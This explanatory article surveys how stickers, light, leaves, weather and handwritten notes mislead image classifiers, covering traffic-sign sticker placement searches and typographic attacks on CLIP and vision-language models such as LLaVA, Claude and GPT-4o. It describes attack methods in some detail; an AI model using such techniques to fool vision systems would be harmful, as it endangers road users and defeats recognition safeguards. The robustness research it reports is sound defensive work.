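# How stickers, weather and lighting mislead image classifiers

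## What a natural perturbation is and how robustness to it is defined

An image classifier is a program that labels what a picture shows, choosing from a fixed list. Carmakers use classifiers to read traffic signs, and phone makers use them to sort photographs. A classifier can choose the wrong label when the picture changes in a way that would hardly hinder a person, such as a sticker on the sign, falling snow or low sun shining into the lens. Such a change is a natural perturbation if nobody made it to mislead a classifier and the correct label stays the same. Loosely, robustness is how well a classifier's accuracy holds up under these changes.

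For years, most researchers used the term "robustness" loosely. In *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) reviewed 53 studies and found hardly any formal definitions, although researchers kept reporting large losses of accuracy on degraded images, often as much as 30 to 40%.

### From pixels to a label

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each made up of three numbers, for red, green and blue. The classifier runs these numbers through a long series of simple calculations to get a score for each label on its list, and its answer is the label with the highest score. Suppose a classifier for speed-limit signs gives "50" a score of 0.48 and "80" a score of 0.45. Its answer is "50", as it would be with scores of 0.99 and 0.01, but with scores this close, a shift of a few hundredths can change the answer to "80".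 An ordinary classifier has no label for "cannot tell", so it picks a label even when the picture is black.

Most classifiers follow one of two designs. A convolutional network passes the same small filters over every part of the picture, so an edge or texture produces the same response wherever it lies. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches, treats them much as language software treats words, and combines information from all of them at every step. A transformer has to learn almost everything about two-dimensional layout from examples, and it needs many of them. Transformers trained only on ImageNet scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, but they matched or outperformed those networks when trained on 14 million to 300 million pictures.

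To train either kind of network, a program feeds it labelled pictures and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it until its answers mostly match the labels. Researchers then measure its accuracy on pictures that were not used in training. The collection they use most is ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes its standard form, which has 1,000 labels, 1,281,167 training pictures, 50,000 validation pictures and 100,000 test pictures. The organisers don't release the test labels, so papers usually report results on the validation pictures. A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures it labels correctly.

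ImageNet gives each picture one label, confirmed by a vote of paid online workers, and some of these labels are wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues rechecked 1,500 test pictures by hand and found five errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation set and estimated that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. They also found that a third of the pictures needed more than one label and 3.8% showed nothing on the list. With the new labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for conventionally trained classifiers and by 5 to 6% for large language models that accept pictures. Wrong labels matter less when comparing results on the same pictures before and after a change, because most of them affect both results.

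In the broad sense, a distribution shift is any difference between the pictures a classifier was trained on and those it is given in use. Drenkow and colleagues use the term more narrowly. In their example, a sign-reading system undergoes a shift when it is moved to a country with different signs and a different script, whereas a snow-covered sign in Florida is just an improbable draw from the original distribution. They acknowledge that the distinction depends on what one assumes about the world. Someone who assumes that it never snows in Florida has to call the snow a shift. Whether or not the snow counts as a shift, the training data probably contain few or no pictures of snow-covered signs.

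### Where a change can enter

When a camera in a moving car photographs a speed-limit sign, sunlight reflects off the sign, travels through the air, the windscreen and the lens, and lands on a sensor. Electronics turn the light into numbers, and software saves them to a file. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues assumed that information about the scene can be lost or distorted at every step. They examined each step with a method of hazard analysis that the chemical industry adopted early. They combined 52 properties of the steps with 17 prompts such as "no", "less" and "other than", and asked what each pairing could mean in practice (for example, that "no" light comes back from a surface). The work took a year and produced 947 entries.

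The change may be on the object itself, such as a sticker, a smear of dirt or a branch that hides one corner. Fog, snow and glare come between the object and the lens. The camera can also change the image through too long or too short an exposure, missed focus, blur from the car's motion, or random speckle in poor light. When the image is saved, strong compression removes fine detail to make the file smaller.

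These changes usually occur together. On a dark street, a camera keeps its shutter open longer, which blurs moving objects, and amplifies the weak signal, which adds noise. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) criticises the usual tests because they apply each change separately and so reveal little about settings where several occur at once.

Most tests also introduce the change at the wrong point in the imaging process. Waiting for fog is slow, so researchers use a program to whiten a finished photograph. Real fog dims the light before the camera sets its exposure and focus, whereas the program runs afterwards. An imitation made by altering a finished digital image is called a corruption, and its strength, usually rated from 1 to 5, is called its severity. Convenience seems to have shaped the research too. Of the studies that Drenkow and colleagues reviewed, 25 concentrated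 on changes in the sensor, typically artificial noise, and only nine on changes in the environment, mostly light and rain.

### Whether the label survives

The condition that the correct label stays the same does more work than it first appears to. With a small sticker near the rim of a speed-limit sign, every driver still reads 50. When wet snow has plastered the whole face, no driver can read it. The sign is still a 50 sign in law, but the number is no longer in the picture, and a classifier that answers "80" has failed at something that nobody could have done. That picture falls outside the definition. What counts is the label that people can read off the picture, whatever the snow is hiding. (A sensible driver would slow down, which is not an answer on the classifier's list.)

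A sign can be covered by more than the small sticker but less than the white disc. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, tried to measure which changes a system should withstand. Under their rule, a change that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the system's either. About 2,000 people took part. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant had to decide whether it contained a car. The altered pictures each had one of eight changes, including frost, blur and brightness, at varying strengths.

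To compare these changes, the researchers put them all on one scale of visual change. A change that people cannot see or that improves the picture scores 0. Any other change scores one minus a standard measure of how much visual information survives, so the score approaches 1 as more information is lost. They then found the score at which people's accuracy dropped by a statistically significant amount. This limit was 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for defocus blur and 0.48 for random shifts of colour. On CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures, the limit for frost fell to 0.61. The limits therefore hold for one task and one kind of picture. They are probably also on the strict side, since a driver has much longer than a fifth of a second to look at a sign.

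The limits make a pass-or-fail test possible, but a model can fail even when its measured loss of accuracy may be due to chance. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, failed for Gaussian noise (random speckle). Within the range that people tolerate, its estimated loss of accuracy was 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61, so the loss may well be chance. Hu and colleagues count it as a fail because they pass a model only if they are 95% confident that it lost no accuracy.

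### The average case and the worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, supplied the definitions that much later work builds on. They start from clean accuracy:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x)=y\big)$$

Here $x$ is a picture and $y$ its correct label. The notation $(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}$ means that one draws a picture and its label at random from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution that also supplied the training data. The classifier is $f$, its answer is $f(x)$, and $\mathbb{P}$ stands for probability. The whole expression is the chance that the answer is right. Corruption robustness puts an altered picture in place of the original and takes an average:

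$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

$C$ is a set of corruptions. Each member $c$ is a procedure that takes in a picture $x$ and returns an altered one, $c(x)$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over corruptions drawn from the set, and the draw is meant to follow their frequency in the real world, so common fog counts for more than rare hail. Adversarial robustness looks similar on paper and measures something else:

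$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\;\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

Now $\delta$ is a set of small numbers to add to the pixels. Its size is $\|\delta\|_p$, where $p$ sets how size is measured, and $b$ is the budget that the size has to stay under. With $p=\infty$, the size is the largest change to any one number in the picture. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a limit of 4/255, or at most four steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The $\min$ selects the permitted change that does the most damage. As written, the formula uses one $\delta$ for all pictures, but attackers usually search for a separate one for each picture, which is harsher.

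A classifier's average accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy in the worst condition. Suppose a road-sign classifier works in ten equally frequent conditions, including clear daylight, rain, fog and low sun straight ahead. It labels every sign wrongly in low sun and every sign correctly in the other nine conditions. Its average accuracy is 90%, but its worst-condition accuracy is 0%. A second classifier that is 85% accurate in every condition has a lower average but a much higher minimum. The average also depends on how often each condition occurs. If low sun makes up 1% of all driving, the first classifier's average rises to 99%, but for a commuter who spends 40% of her driving time facing low sun, it is 60%.

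The minimum in this example runs over ten named conditions, while the one in the adversarial formula runs over tiny additions to the pixels. Robustness in one sense doesn't guarantee robustness in the other. Drenkow and colleagues note that common corruptions often exceed the size limits used in adversarial research, so a classifier could withstand every change within 4/255 and still fail in snow. The average is also limited, because the real frequencies of the conditions are mostly unknown. The usual scores give every corruption and every severity equal weight, including the score for ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's set of fifteen simulated corruptions. Hu and colleagues avoid part of the problem by averaging only within each kind of change and requiring the classifier to pass each kind separately, so good results in rain cannot offset bad ones in frost.

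Training for one kind of robustness does not reliably improve the other. Liu and colleagues compared 55 classifiers and found that, for a given design, training on adversarial pictures raised adversarial robustness but lowered accuracy on most of their test sets of unusual pictures. By contrast, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still made a ResNet-50 for very small pictures switch its answer about 41% less often under everyday changes.

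That last result concerns what Hendrycks and Dietterich call perturbation robustness. In the general sense a perturbation can be as large as a snowstorm, but they reserve the word for slight changes, such as a shift by a single pixel. They test whether the classifier's answer stays the same, right or wrong, so a classifier that gave every image the same label would score perfectly. A smaller network, ResNet-18, changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the picture gradually changed in scale.

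### What "natural" refers to

The word "natural" can describe where a change comes from, what it looks like or how often it happens. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations (2022)* defines "real-world" perturbations by origin, as those that arise by chance or accident, and argues that adversarial robustness is not necessarily a valid measure for them. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) emphasizes frequency, describing commonly witnessed noise that is more likely in the real world than an attack. Drenkow and colleagues require that the change be independent of the classifier, and they also call it rare. A change can be both rare and common in these senses, since snow is scarce in most photograph collections but still far more common than a pattern of pixel changes computed for one particular network.

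Snow that falls on a sign fits all these descriptions, but they disagree once someone selects the images or the angles. Liu and colleagues include two such datasets under natural robustness. ImageNet-A contains unmodified photographs that its makers picked because they were hard for a ResNet-50 to classify. These photographs look natural and came about by accident, but their frequency in the set doesn't indicate how common such pictures are elsewhere. ImageNet-V shows objects from angles that an attack program searched out, so the angles did not come about by accident.

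Suppose someone tries an ordinary sticker in a hundred places on a sign until the classifier gives a wrong answer. Although stickers on signs are common and this one looks like any other, it is an adversarial perturbation by origin, because someone searched for the place. The classifier would receive the same pixels if someone had put the sticker there without searching. A successful search therefore proves that a harmful place exists, but not how often a sticker would land on it by chance. Finding that out requires counting the harmful places among all those where people actually put stickers.

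## Ordinary stickers on German traffic signs

Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022), in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*, compared stickers in random places with stickers in the places a program had picked as most harmful to classification. The team, from Volkswagen and the Technical University of Munich, was concerned with stickers that people put on signs as vandalism, not to fool automated cars. They trained 11 networks to read German traffic signs and pasted images of realistic stickers onto photographs of the signs. Later they repeated part of the experiment outdoors with real stickers.

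The photographs came from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a standard collection of close-up pictures of single signs. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* that it has 51,839 images in 43 classes. Their own collection has more than a million images in 454 classes, but researchers still use GTSRB widely. Modern networks classify its unaltered pictures almost perfectly. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 for *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* that labelled 99.2% of 2,000 test pictures correctly.

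Bayzidi and colleagues trained 11 networks, all convolutional, the deepest with 152 layers. The stickers went on five kinds of sign: the 30 km/h limit, yield, stop, no entry and children crossing. A car that misreads any of them could cause an accident. The signs come in three shapes (circle, triangle and octagon).

### Making the sticker fit the photograph

A bright, sharp sticker pasted onto a dim, blurred photograph stands out in a way that a real sticker would not. A network might then fail because of this mismatch, and the test would reveal little about stickers on the road. Bayzidi and colleagues therefore adjusted each sticker to match each photograph in three steps.

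The first step sets the sticker's brightness. The program averages the photograph's pixel values, divides the result by a constant to get a number between 0 and 2, and multiplies the sticker's pixel values by that number. A mid-grey photograph leaves the sticker unchanged, and a photograph half as bright halves the sticker's pixel values. The second step sets the contrast, which the team measured as the standard deviation of the pixel values, or how widely they spread around their average. The program multiplies the sticker's pixel values by the photograph's standard deviation divided by the sticker's, so a sticker in a hazy photograph loses contrast too. This multiplication also changes the sticker's brightness, so the match is only approximate.

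The last step blurs the sticker to match the photograph, although even a well-matched sticker still corrupts the image. The program scores the photograph's sharpness by how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ, then smears the sticker sideways to imitate the motion of a car. The width of the smear is 13 pixels minus the sharpness score, so a blurrier photograph gets a more heavily smeared sticker.

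### Three ways to choose the place

Random placement simulates a passer-by who puts stickers on a sign without a plan. The program picks stickers from a pool and places them anywhere on the sign. The team repeated this 100 times for each experiment and checked that the stickers had covered every part of the sign at least once.

Saliency-based placement is meant to cover the spots that the network relies on. For every pixel, the program calculates how much the score for the sign's class would change if that pixel changed slightly. It puts the first sticker where this value is highest, excludes that area and a margin around it, and then puts the next sticker where the value is highest in the rest of the image.

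The third method, which the team calls Monte Carlo placement, keeps the best of many random tries. It relies on the loss, a number that rises as the network gives the correct label a lower score. Let $o$ be the stickers already in place and $s$ a new one in some position. The program calculates

$$L(o+s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(x_i+o+s,\;y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is one of $n$ photographs, $y_i$ is its correct label, $\ell$ is the loss on one photograph, and the plus signs stand for pasting. It tries every sticker in the pool at 100 random positions and keeps the sticker and position with the highest $L$. It then starts again with that sticker fixed in place. Because $L$ is an average over all the photographs, a position wins only if it does harm in general, and a quirk of one picture is not enough.

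### What the stickers covered

Up to five random stickers, covering up to about 20% of the sign, caused no significant drop in accuracy. With Monte Carlo placement, two or three stickers reduced accuracy on the "children crossing" sign to nearly zero. Saliency-based placement reduced accuracy less than Monte Carlo placement on all five signs, although the two methods covered almost the same area.

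The 30 km/h sign was the most vulnerable of the five to stickers, and the stop sign was the least. Only the digit 3 distinguishes the 30 sign from the 20 and 80 signs, since all three have the same red ring, white disc and zero. A sticker over a small area near the middle can therefore hide the only distinguishing feature. The children on the warning sign are also in the middle. A stop sign has four letters spread across its face and an outline that no other sign in the collection shares, so a sticker over one letter leaves the other three and the outline visible. Searches on different networks found no common spot for the sticker.

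How easily a sticker can make a network misread a sign thus depends on the other labels in the list. If 30 were the only speed limit in the collection, a network could recognise the sign by its red ring alone, and a sticker over the 3 would probably do little harm.

Saxena and colleagues found the same pattern using black squares instead of stickers, each covering about 8% of the picture. For a small network with ordinary training, a square at the border raised the error by about 3%, while squares in the four central positions raised it to between 50 and 59%. They note that speed limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike once the square hides the digits.

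They would also look alike to a driver, which complicates the result for the 30 sign. Stickers that hide the whole 3 fall outside the definition of a natural perturbation, but if they hide half of it, a person may still recognise the 3 when the network does not. Bayzidi and colleagues report no test with human readers like the one Hu and colleagues ran for frost and blur, so some of the most damaging sticker layouts may have fooled people too. Consistent with this, they advise designers that a system reporting 30 km/h should be able to point to a visible 3.

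The finding about random stickers also calls for caution because it is an average over 100 layouts and 11 networks. If one layout in fifty made every network fail, the average accuracy would fall by only two percentage points, which could easily count as no significant drop.

Stickers were harmful in much the same places for different networks. Those that the search positioned to fool ResNet-18 cut its average accuracy on the five signs to 8.55%. The same stickers cut the average across all 11 networks to 30.26%. The two VGG networks, an older and simpler design, were the most resistant, but even they fell to 36 and 39% when the search targeted them directly. Carmakers therefore cannot assume that different networks, at least convolutional ones, have different weak spots.

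### Real stickers, seen from a moving car

The best-known experiment with stickers on real signs is older and had a different aim. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) used a computer to design black and white stickers that would make a network misread a stop sign from many distances and angles. (Most later papers cite the 2018 version, which lists Eykholt as first author.) They made the stickers look like graffiti or abstract art, which drivers are used to seeing on signs, but the stickers are still adversarial perturbations because they were designed to mislead the network.

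In video taken from a moving car, a network for American signs classified the stop sign as a 45 mph limit in 28 of 33 sampled frames. A second network, which the team had trained on a modified version of the German collection, classified it as a limit of 80 in 28 of 32 frames. In the laboratory, a graffiti-like design misled the first network in 10 of 15 photographs.

In their own field tests, Bayzidi and colleagues tried this method, an adversarial patch (a printed pattern designed to work anywhere on an object), and ordinary-looking stickers placed at positions found by the Monte Carlo search. They fixed a phone to the dashboard and filmed each sign while driving towards it from 50 metres away. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they picked three networks for "children crossing" and two for each of the other signs. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

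| On the sign | 30 km/h | Yield | Stop | No entry | Children crossing | Share of sign covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.85 | 100 | 100 | 99.64 | 100 | 0 |
| Ordinary stickers in searched positions | 0.71 | 2.59 | 100 | 5.15 | 0.7 | 18.06 |
| Stickers designed by the method of Evtimov and colleagues | 29.22 | 67.12 | 100 | 71.95 | 1.13 | 19.9 |
| Adversarial patch | 100 | 99.37 | 100 | 100 | 99.37 | 23.96 |

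Ordinary stickers did more harm than the specially designed patterns and covered less of the sign. After inspecting the results, Bayzidi and colleagues concluded that when the method of Evtimov and colleagues worked, it was because the stickers covered important features, and that the pattern itself contributed little.

That conclusion may hold only for real signs filmed from a distance. In a purely digital test, Saxena and colleagues computed a separate patch for each picture and placed it at a random position, covering 2.4% of the image. The accuracy of their ResNet-50 fell from 99.2% to 76.6%, so the pattern caused the drop there. Fine patterns can lose their effect when they are printed and filmed from 50 metres by a moving camera, but a sticker over a digit still hides it.

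Bayzidi and colleagues' networks classified the stop sign correctly in every condition, unlike the networks in Evtimov and colleagues' well-known attack on stop signs. Evtimov and colleagues used shallow networks and images of 32 by 32 pixels, while Bayzidi and colleagues used deeper networks and images of 299 by 299. The difference in networks is a plausible explanation for the different results, though neither study isolates its effect.

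The field tests cover few independent encounters, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. They also left out random stickers, so the reassuring finding that a passer-by's sticker rarely matters rests entirely on digital pasting. The team notes that it did not try fluorescent stickers, which could stand out strongly and make the rest of the picture look dark. Stickers with words on them raise a different problem for models that can read.

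### Searches with shadows, light and leaves

Researchers have since run similar searches with changes that need no printing. Zhong and colleagues used shadows in 2022. In *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, Hsiao, Huang and colleagues used patches of light, such as sunlight reflected from a building or a headlamp beam. They trained a program to imitate how light changes a sign's appearance, then searched for circular patches that would mislead a network.

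With up to 120 tries per picture, the search succeeded on 61 to 65% of daytime pictures from the German collection and 93 to 94% of dark ones. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that the German training pictures include too few night scenes, because an American collection with many of them did not show the same consistent gap. They also tested four working signs on their campus with reflected sunlight by day and a torch at night, and the network misread all four both times. The team stresses that such light can fall on a sign without an attacker. Training on pictures with misleading patches cut the search's daytime success rate to between 12 and 21%.

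In *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (2025), Khan, Choi and colleagues tested digital shadows, light patches and obstructions on German and Iranian signs. The networks that held up best, especially against changes in lighting, contained a spatial transformer, a component that learns to crop and straighten the sign before the rest of the network classifies it.

In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim (2024) pasted maple, oak and poplar leaves onto one photograph each of five American signs. A program tried each leaf at a grid of positions, in eight rotations and at sizes from 10 to 50% of the sign's area. For 10 of the 15 pairs of sign and leaf, the network misread the sign in at least one placement. It misread the merge sign as "pedestrian crossing" with all three leaves, each time with a score above 96%. It never misread the yield sign,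 and it misread the stop sign only with the maple leaf. The largest leaves hide half the sign, which would make it hard for some drivers to read too.

Researchers can also search for wear and tear that misleads a classifier. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that a team led by Seong Tae Kim of Kyung Hee University developed AdvWT, a program that generates damaged signs. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, the damage misled several kinds of network and also worked in the physical world.

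### How likely harm is without a search

The published results give little information about how many of the possible placements are harmful. Etim's program tested a grid of positions, so the share of positions at which the network misclassified the sign would estimate how often a leaf of that size causes an error when it lands at random. But the results table gives only one outcome for each pair of sign and leaf.

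Positions where a patch of light misleads a network are probably not rare. With only 40 tries per picture, the search by Hsiao and colleagues misled the networks on about half of the daytime German pictures and at least 85% of the dark ones. But the search uses the network's scores to decide where to try next, so 40 guided tries are more likely to succeed than 40 random patches, and the results can't be converted into the odds of an error on a real street.

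Harm by chance is probably rare in any single encounter. Bayzidi and colleagues' results with random stickers suggest this, as does the small size of the features that a sticker has to hit. If three stickers must land on three particular spots, and each spot takes up 1% of the possible positions, the chance is about six in a million, because the stickers can fill the spots in six orders. Light and leaves also move, which provides a further safeguard. A patch of sun that covers the digit in one video frame may be off it a second later, and a car can compare many frames before it acts.

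If a car passes 50 signs a day and misreads one in 10,000, its driver will see a misreading about every 200 days, but a carmaker with 100,000 such cars on the road will have 500 misreadings a day. In the field tests, the wrong answer persisted through almost the whole approach, so comparing frames would not have helped. Because stickers stay in place, every car with the same network would make the same mistake at that sign until somebody cleaned it, and the errors would be concentrated at a few places.

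Both answers are right, and the second matters more to anyone who has to approve a fleet. Neither can be precise yet, because none of these studies recorded where people put stickers. The six-in-a-million figure assumes all positions are equally likely. If vandals prefer the middle of a sign, where the digits and pictures are, the true figure is higher.

### Photographs of signs that are already damaged

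Collections of real damaged signs avoid the doubts about pasting, and several appeared in 2025 and 2026. For *Training a Neural Network for Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification*, Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues (2025) collected 5,746 photographs of 26 kinds of sign, taken by volunteers in city streets. Some signs were fully visible and others were partly hidden by things such as branches and billboards. A network trained only on fully visible signs correctly labelled 95% of visible signs but only 64% of partly hidden ones. It performed worst when more than 50 to 60% of the sign was hidden.

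The random stickers that Bayzidi and colleagues found harmless covered at most about a fifth of the sign, which may explain the contrast with the loss of 31 percentage points. The volunteers looked specifically for covered signs, so their photographs do not show how often a driver meets one. Two other networks scored only 56 and 52% on covered signs. Similar networks did about as badly on the full collection when the team retrained only their last layer, so weak training may explain those low scores as much as the branches do.

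Gimaletdinova and colleagues also tried to replace the photographs with imitations by drawing squares and stripes over pictures of visible signs. Two networks trained on these pictures reached 55 to 82% on real covered signs. The best network reached 99% when the training pictures included real covered signs. However, the team does not describe how they divided the photographs between training and testing. If pictures of the same physical sign were in both parts, the 99% is too high.

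Two other collections record the condition of signs without testing whether a network can still read them. Mok, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification*, assembled 970 pairs of photographs from the records of National Highways, which runs England's main roads. Each pair shows a sign undamaged and again at a later inspection. Only 20 carry the label "vandalised", the rarest of the nine categories, against 184 with a loose or detached face. The team's best model could tell whether a sign had a defect with a score of 0.94 out of 1, but naming the defect brought the score down to about 0.60. (Both scores penalise missed defects as well as false alarms.)

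In *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment*, Zhang, Owor and colleagues (2025) used a laser scanner to measure indirectly how strongly signs in Columbia, Missouri, reflect light back to its source. Drivers need this reflection to see signs by headlamp at night. The system flagged 68 of 462 signs, about one in seven, for immediate replacement because they reflected too little. Neither collection is a random sample of a country's signs, but both suggest that a maker who worries only about stickers is overlooking more common kinds of damage. In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) generate images of dirty and worn German signs by computer, which makes examples of rare damage easier to obtain.

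Bayzidi and colleagues suggested adding stickered signs to the training pictures but did not try it. *Data Augmentation for Occlusion Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Using Deep Learning* reports a test of a similar idea. Training on artificially covered signs raised the accuracy of GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, by 17% on signs with 61 to 70% of their area hidden, but lowered it by 2% on signs with 1 to 10% hidden. Across these two groups combined, the training improves accuracy if a car meets at least one heavily covered sign for every eight or nine lightly covered ones.

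## Handwritten notes stuck on everyday objects

A network trained only to classify German traffic signs doesn't recognize English words, so it processes a word on a sticker as just a shape that hides part of the sign. Some newer models can read text in images, and a word can mislead them without hiding anything. The best-known example is CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. It relates images to text, and it uses labels written by the user instead of a fixed list.

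### How CLIP chooses a label

CLIP has two networks. One turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the other turns a phrase such as "a photo of an apple" into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained both networks together on 400 million pictures and their accompanying texts from the web, as Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) describe in *Not What You Asked For*. The training made the vectors of a picture and its text point in similar directions, and the vectors of mismatched pairs point in different directions.

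To label a new picture, CLIP compares its vector $v$ with the vector $t_k$ of each label on the list and picks the label with the highest cosine similarity:

$$\hat{k}=\arg\max_k\frac{v\cdot t_k}{\|v\|\,\|t_k\|}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose, for simplicity, that vectors have only two numbers, and that the label "apple" is (1, 0) and the label "iPod" is (0, 1). If CLIP converts a photograph of an apple to (0.8, 0.3), its similarity is 0.94 to "apple" and 0.35 to "iPod". Suppose a note reading "iPod" stuck on the apple adds 0.7 to the second number. The similarities become 0.62 and 0.78, and CLIP labels the photograph "iPod", although the apple is as visible as before and contributes as much to the vector.

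Real similarities are much closer together. In simulated household scenes, Iranmanesh and Liu measured similarities of 0.28 to 0.30 for the object a robot was looking for and 0.17 to 0.25 for other objects, so a written word doesn't have to raise another object's similarity much to make it the best match.

### Why writing affects the image vector

Pictures on the web often contain words that also appear in the text beside them, such as the title on a book cover or the name on a shop front. A network that can read those words can match more pictures to their texts, which is probably why CLIP learned to read. Its training included no separate task for distinguishing an object from its written name.

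In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found a unit inside CLIP that responded to photographs of Spider-Man, comic drawings of him and the written word "spider". A person-detecting unit in an older network responded to photographs of faces, but hardly at all to drawings or text. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, another CLIP unit responded to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$", so adding those characters to an image of a dog could make CLIP label it a piggy bank.

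In the best-known demonstration, CLIP labelled an apple as an iPod when it had a handwritten note reading "iPod" on it, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. In another test, Goh and colleagues overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The researchers called this a typographic attack, and OpenAI pointed out that it needs "no more technology than pen and paper".

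These percentages only show how strongly CLIP matches a picture to each label compared with the other labels it was given. "An apple with a note reading 'iPod'" would describe the first picture better than either "apple" or "iPod", but a list of plain object names doesn't include that description.

### Over a thousand notes and their blank copies

To measure how often a written word changes a classifier's answer, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) assembled *SCAM*, a collection of 1,162 photographs of objects with sticky notes beside them. Nine people took the pictures with nine different phones, indoors and outdoors. Each note shows an unrelated handwritten English word, such as "taxi" next to a clock. The collection has 660 object labels and 206 words, including some from traffic, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn".

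For every photograph, the team made a copy in which they painted over the writing in the note's own colour, leaving a blank note of the same size in the same place. Most models labelled more than 97% of the copies correctly, so the writing causes almost all of the loss in accuracy. Little of it comes from the note hiding part of the scene or adding a bright square. On the German signs, by contrast, most of the harm came from what the stickers covered.

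The blank copies can't show whether the word's meaning matters or whether any scribble would have the same effect. The scoring helps answer this because each model had to choose between only two labels, the object and the word on the note. A model merely confused by the scribble would score about 50%. One of OpenAI's own CLIP models, ViT-L-14-336, scored 34%, so it must have been responding to the word.

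The scores are also hard to apply elsewhere because there are only two labels. A classifier without "taxi" on its list can't output that label, though the written word may still make "bus" more likely. A longer list would also make the clean pictures harder to classify, since a clock is harder to tell from a barometer than from a taxi.

The handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-type models. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for some of these models and for some larger conversational models.

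| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Digitally added word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.22 | 33.85 | 26.44 |
| CLIP ViT-B-32 (trained on LAION-2B) | 98.45 | 74.68 | 56.16 |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.22 | 81.40 | 75.45 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.50 | 58.43 | 61.45 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 98.97 | 84.85 | 85.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31 | 91.13 | 90.28 |
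| GPT-4o | 99.48 | 96.82 | 94.58 |

The words hardly affected 13 of the models, whose scores on blank and written notes differ by less than two points. These models had the least training data and probably never learned to read well. They are also worse at recognising objects, scoring 73 to 91% on the blank notes. Without them, the average loss is about 30 points.

Models with the same vision transformer design scored between 68 and 92% on the handwritten notes, depending on their training data. One scored 89% after training on a broad collection of web pictures. Another scored only 71% after its makers used an OpenAI CLIP model to select the training pictures that best matched their captions. Such a filter probably favours pictures containing words that repeat the caption, and a model trained on them learns to rely on words even more.

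Transformers that cut the picture into smaller patches tended to do worse, perhaps because small patches preserve fine strokes. SigLIP, a relative of CLIP with a different training rule, did better than CLIP on average when trained on the same data. The number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) made no clear difference, but larger notes caused more errors.

Most earlier studies had added the words by computer, so Westerhoff and colleagues also made a third set in which they typed each word back onto its blank note. They consider the typed words a good stand-in for handwriting, and models that did well on one set mostly did well on the other. But typed words lowered the 99 models' accuracy by 36 points on average, 10 more than handwritten ones. Models that scored above 90% on blank notes were misled by only the typed version of a photograph in about 154 cases on average, and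 by only the handwritten version in 18. Clean type is probably easier for the models to read. Digital tests therefore tend to overstate the harm from real notes for CLIP-type models.

### Models that can answer questions

LLaVA, Claude and GPT-4o combine a vision network with a large language model. Westerhoff and colleagues showed them each photograph and asked which of the two things it depicted. The three LLaVA 1.6 models all use OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336 as their vision network, but the largest scored 85% on the handwritten notes, while the two smaller ones scored 58%. A stronger language model can apparently make up for much of the vision network's weakness. Size doesn't guarantee a high score, though, since Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored only 71%.

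Two simple remedies failed. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made almost no difference. The team also trained a small LLaVA model with a vision network that had been less affected by the notes when tested alone. Accuracy with handwritten notes fell from 55% to 45%, but the new model also did worse with blank notes, and the team had not tuned its training.

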